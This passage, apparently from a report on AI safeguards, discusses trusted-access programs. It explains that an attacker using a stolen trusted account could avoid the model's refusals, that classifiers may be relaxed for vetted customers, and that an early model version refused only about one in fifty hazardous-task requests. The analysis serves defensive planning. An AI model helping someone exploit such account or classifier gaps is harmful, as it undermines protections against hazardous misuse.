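Trusted access also carries a risk that erasure would avoid. An attacker who steals or borrows a trusted user's account may not need to bypass the model's refusals. OpenAI plans for compromised trusted accounts as a threat, and individual members of an approved team can't use Daybreak Blue until they turn on stronger account security.

Trained refusals matter most for vetted customers, because some of the classifiers may be relaxed for them. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have refused about one in fifty of their requests for help with SecureBio's hazardous task. A member of the public who made the same request would still have run into the classifiers.
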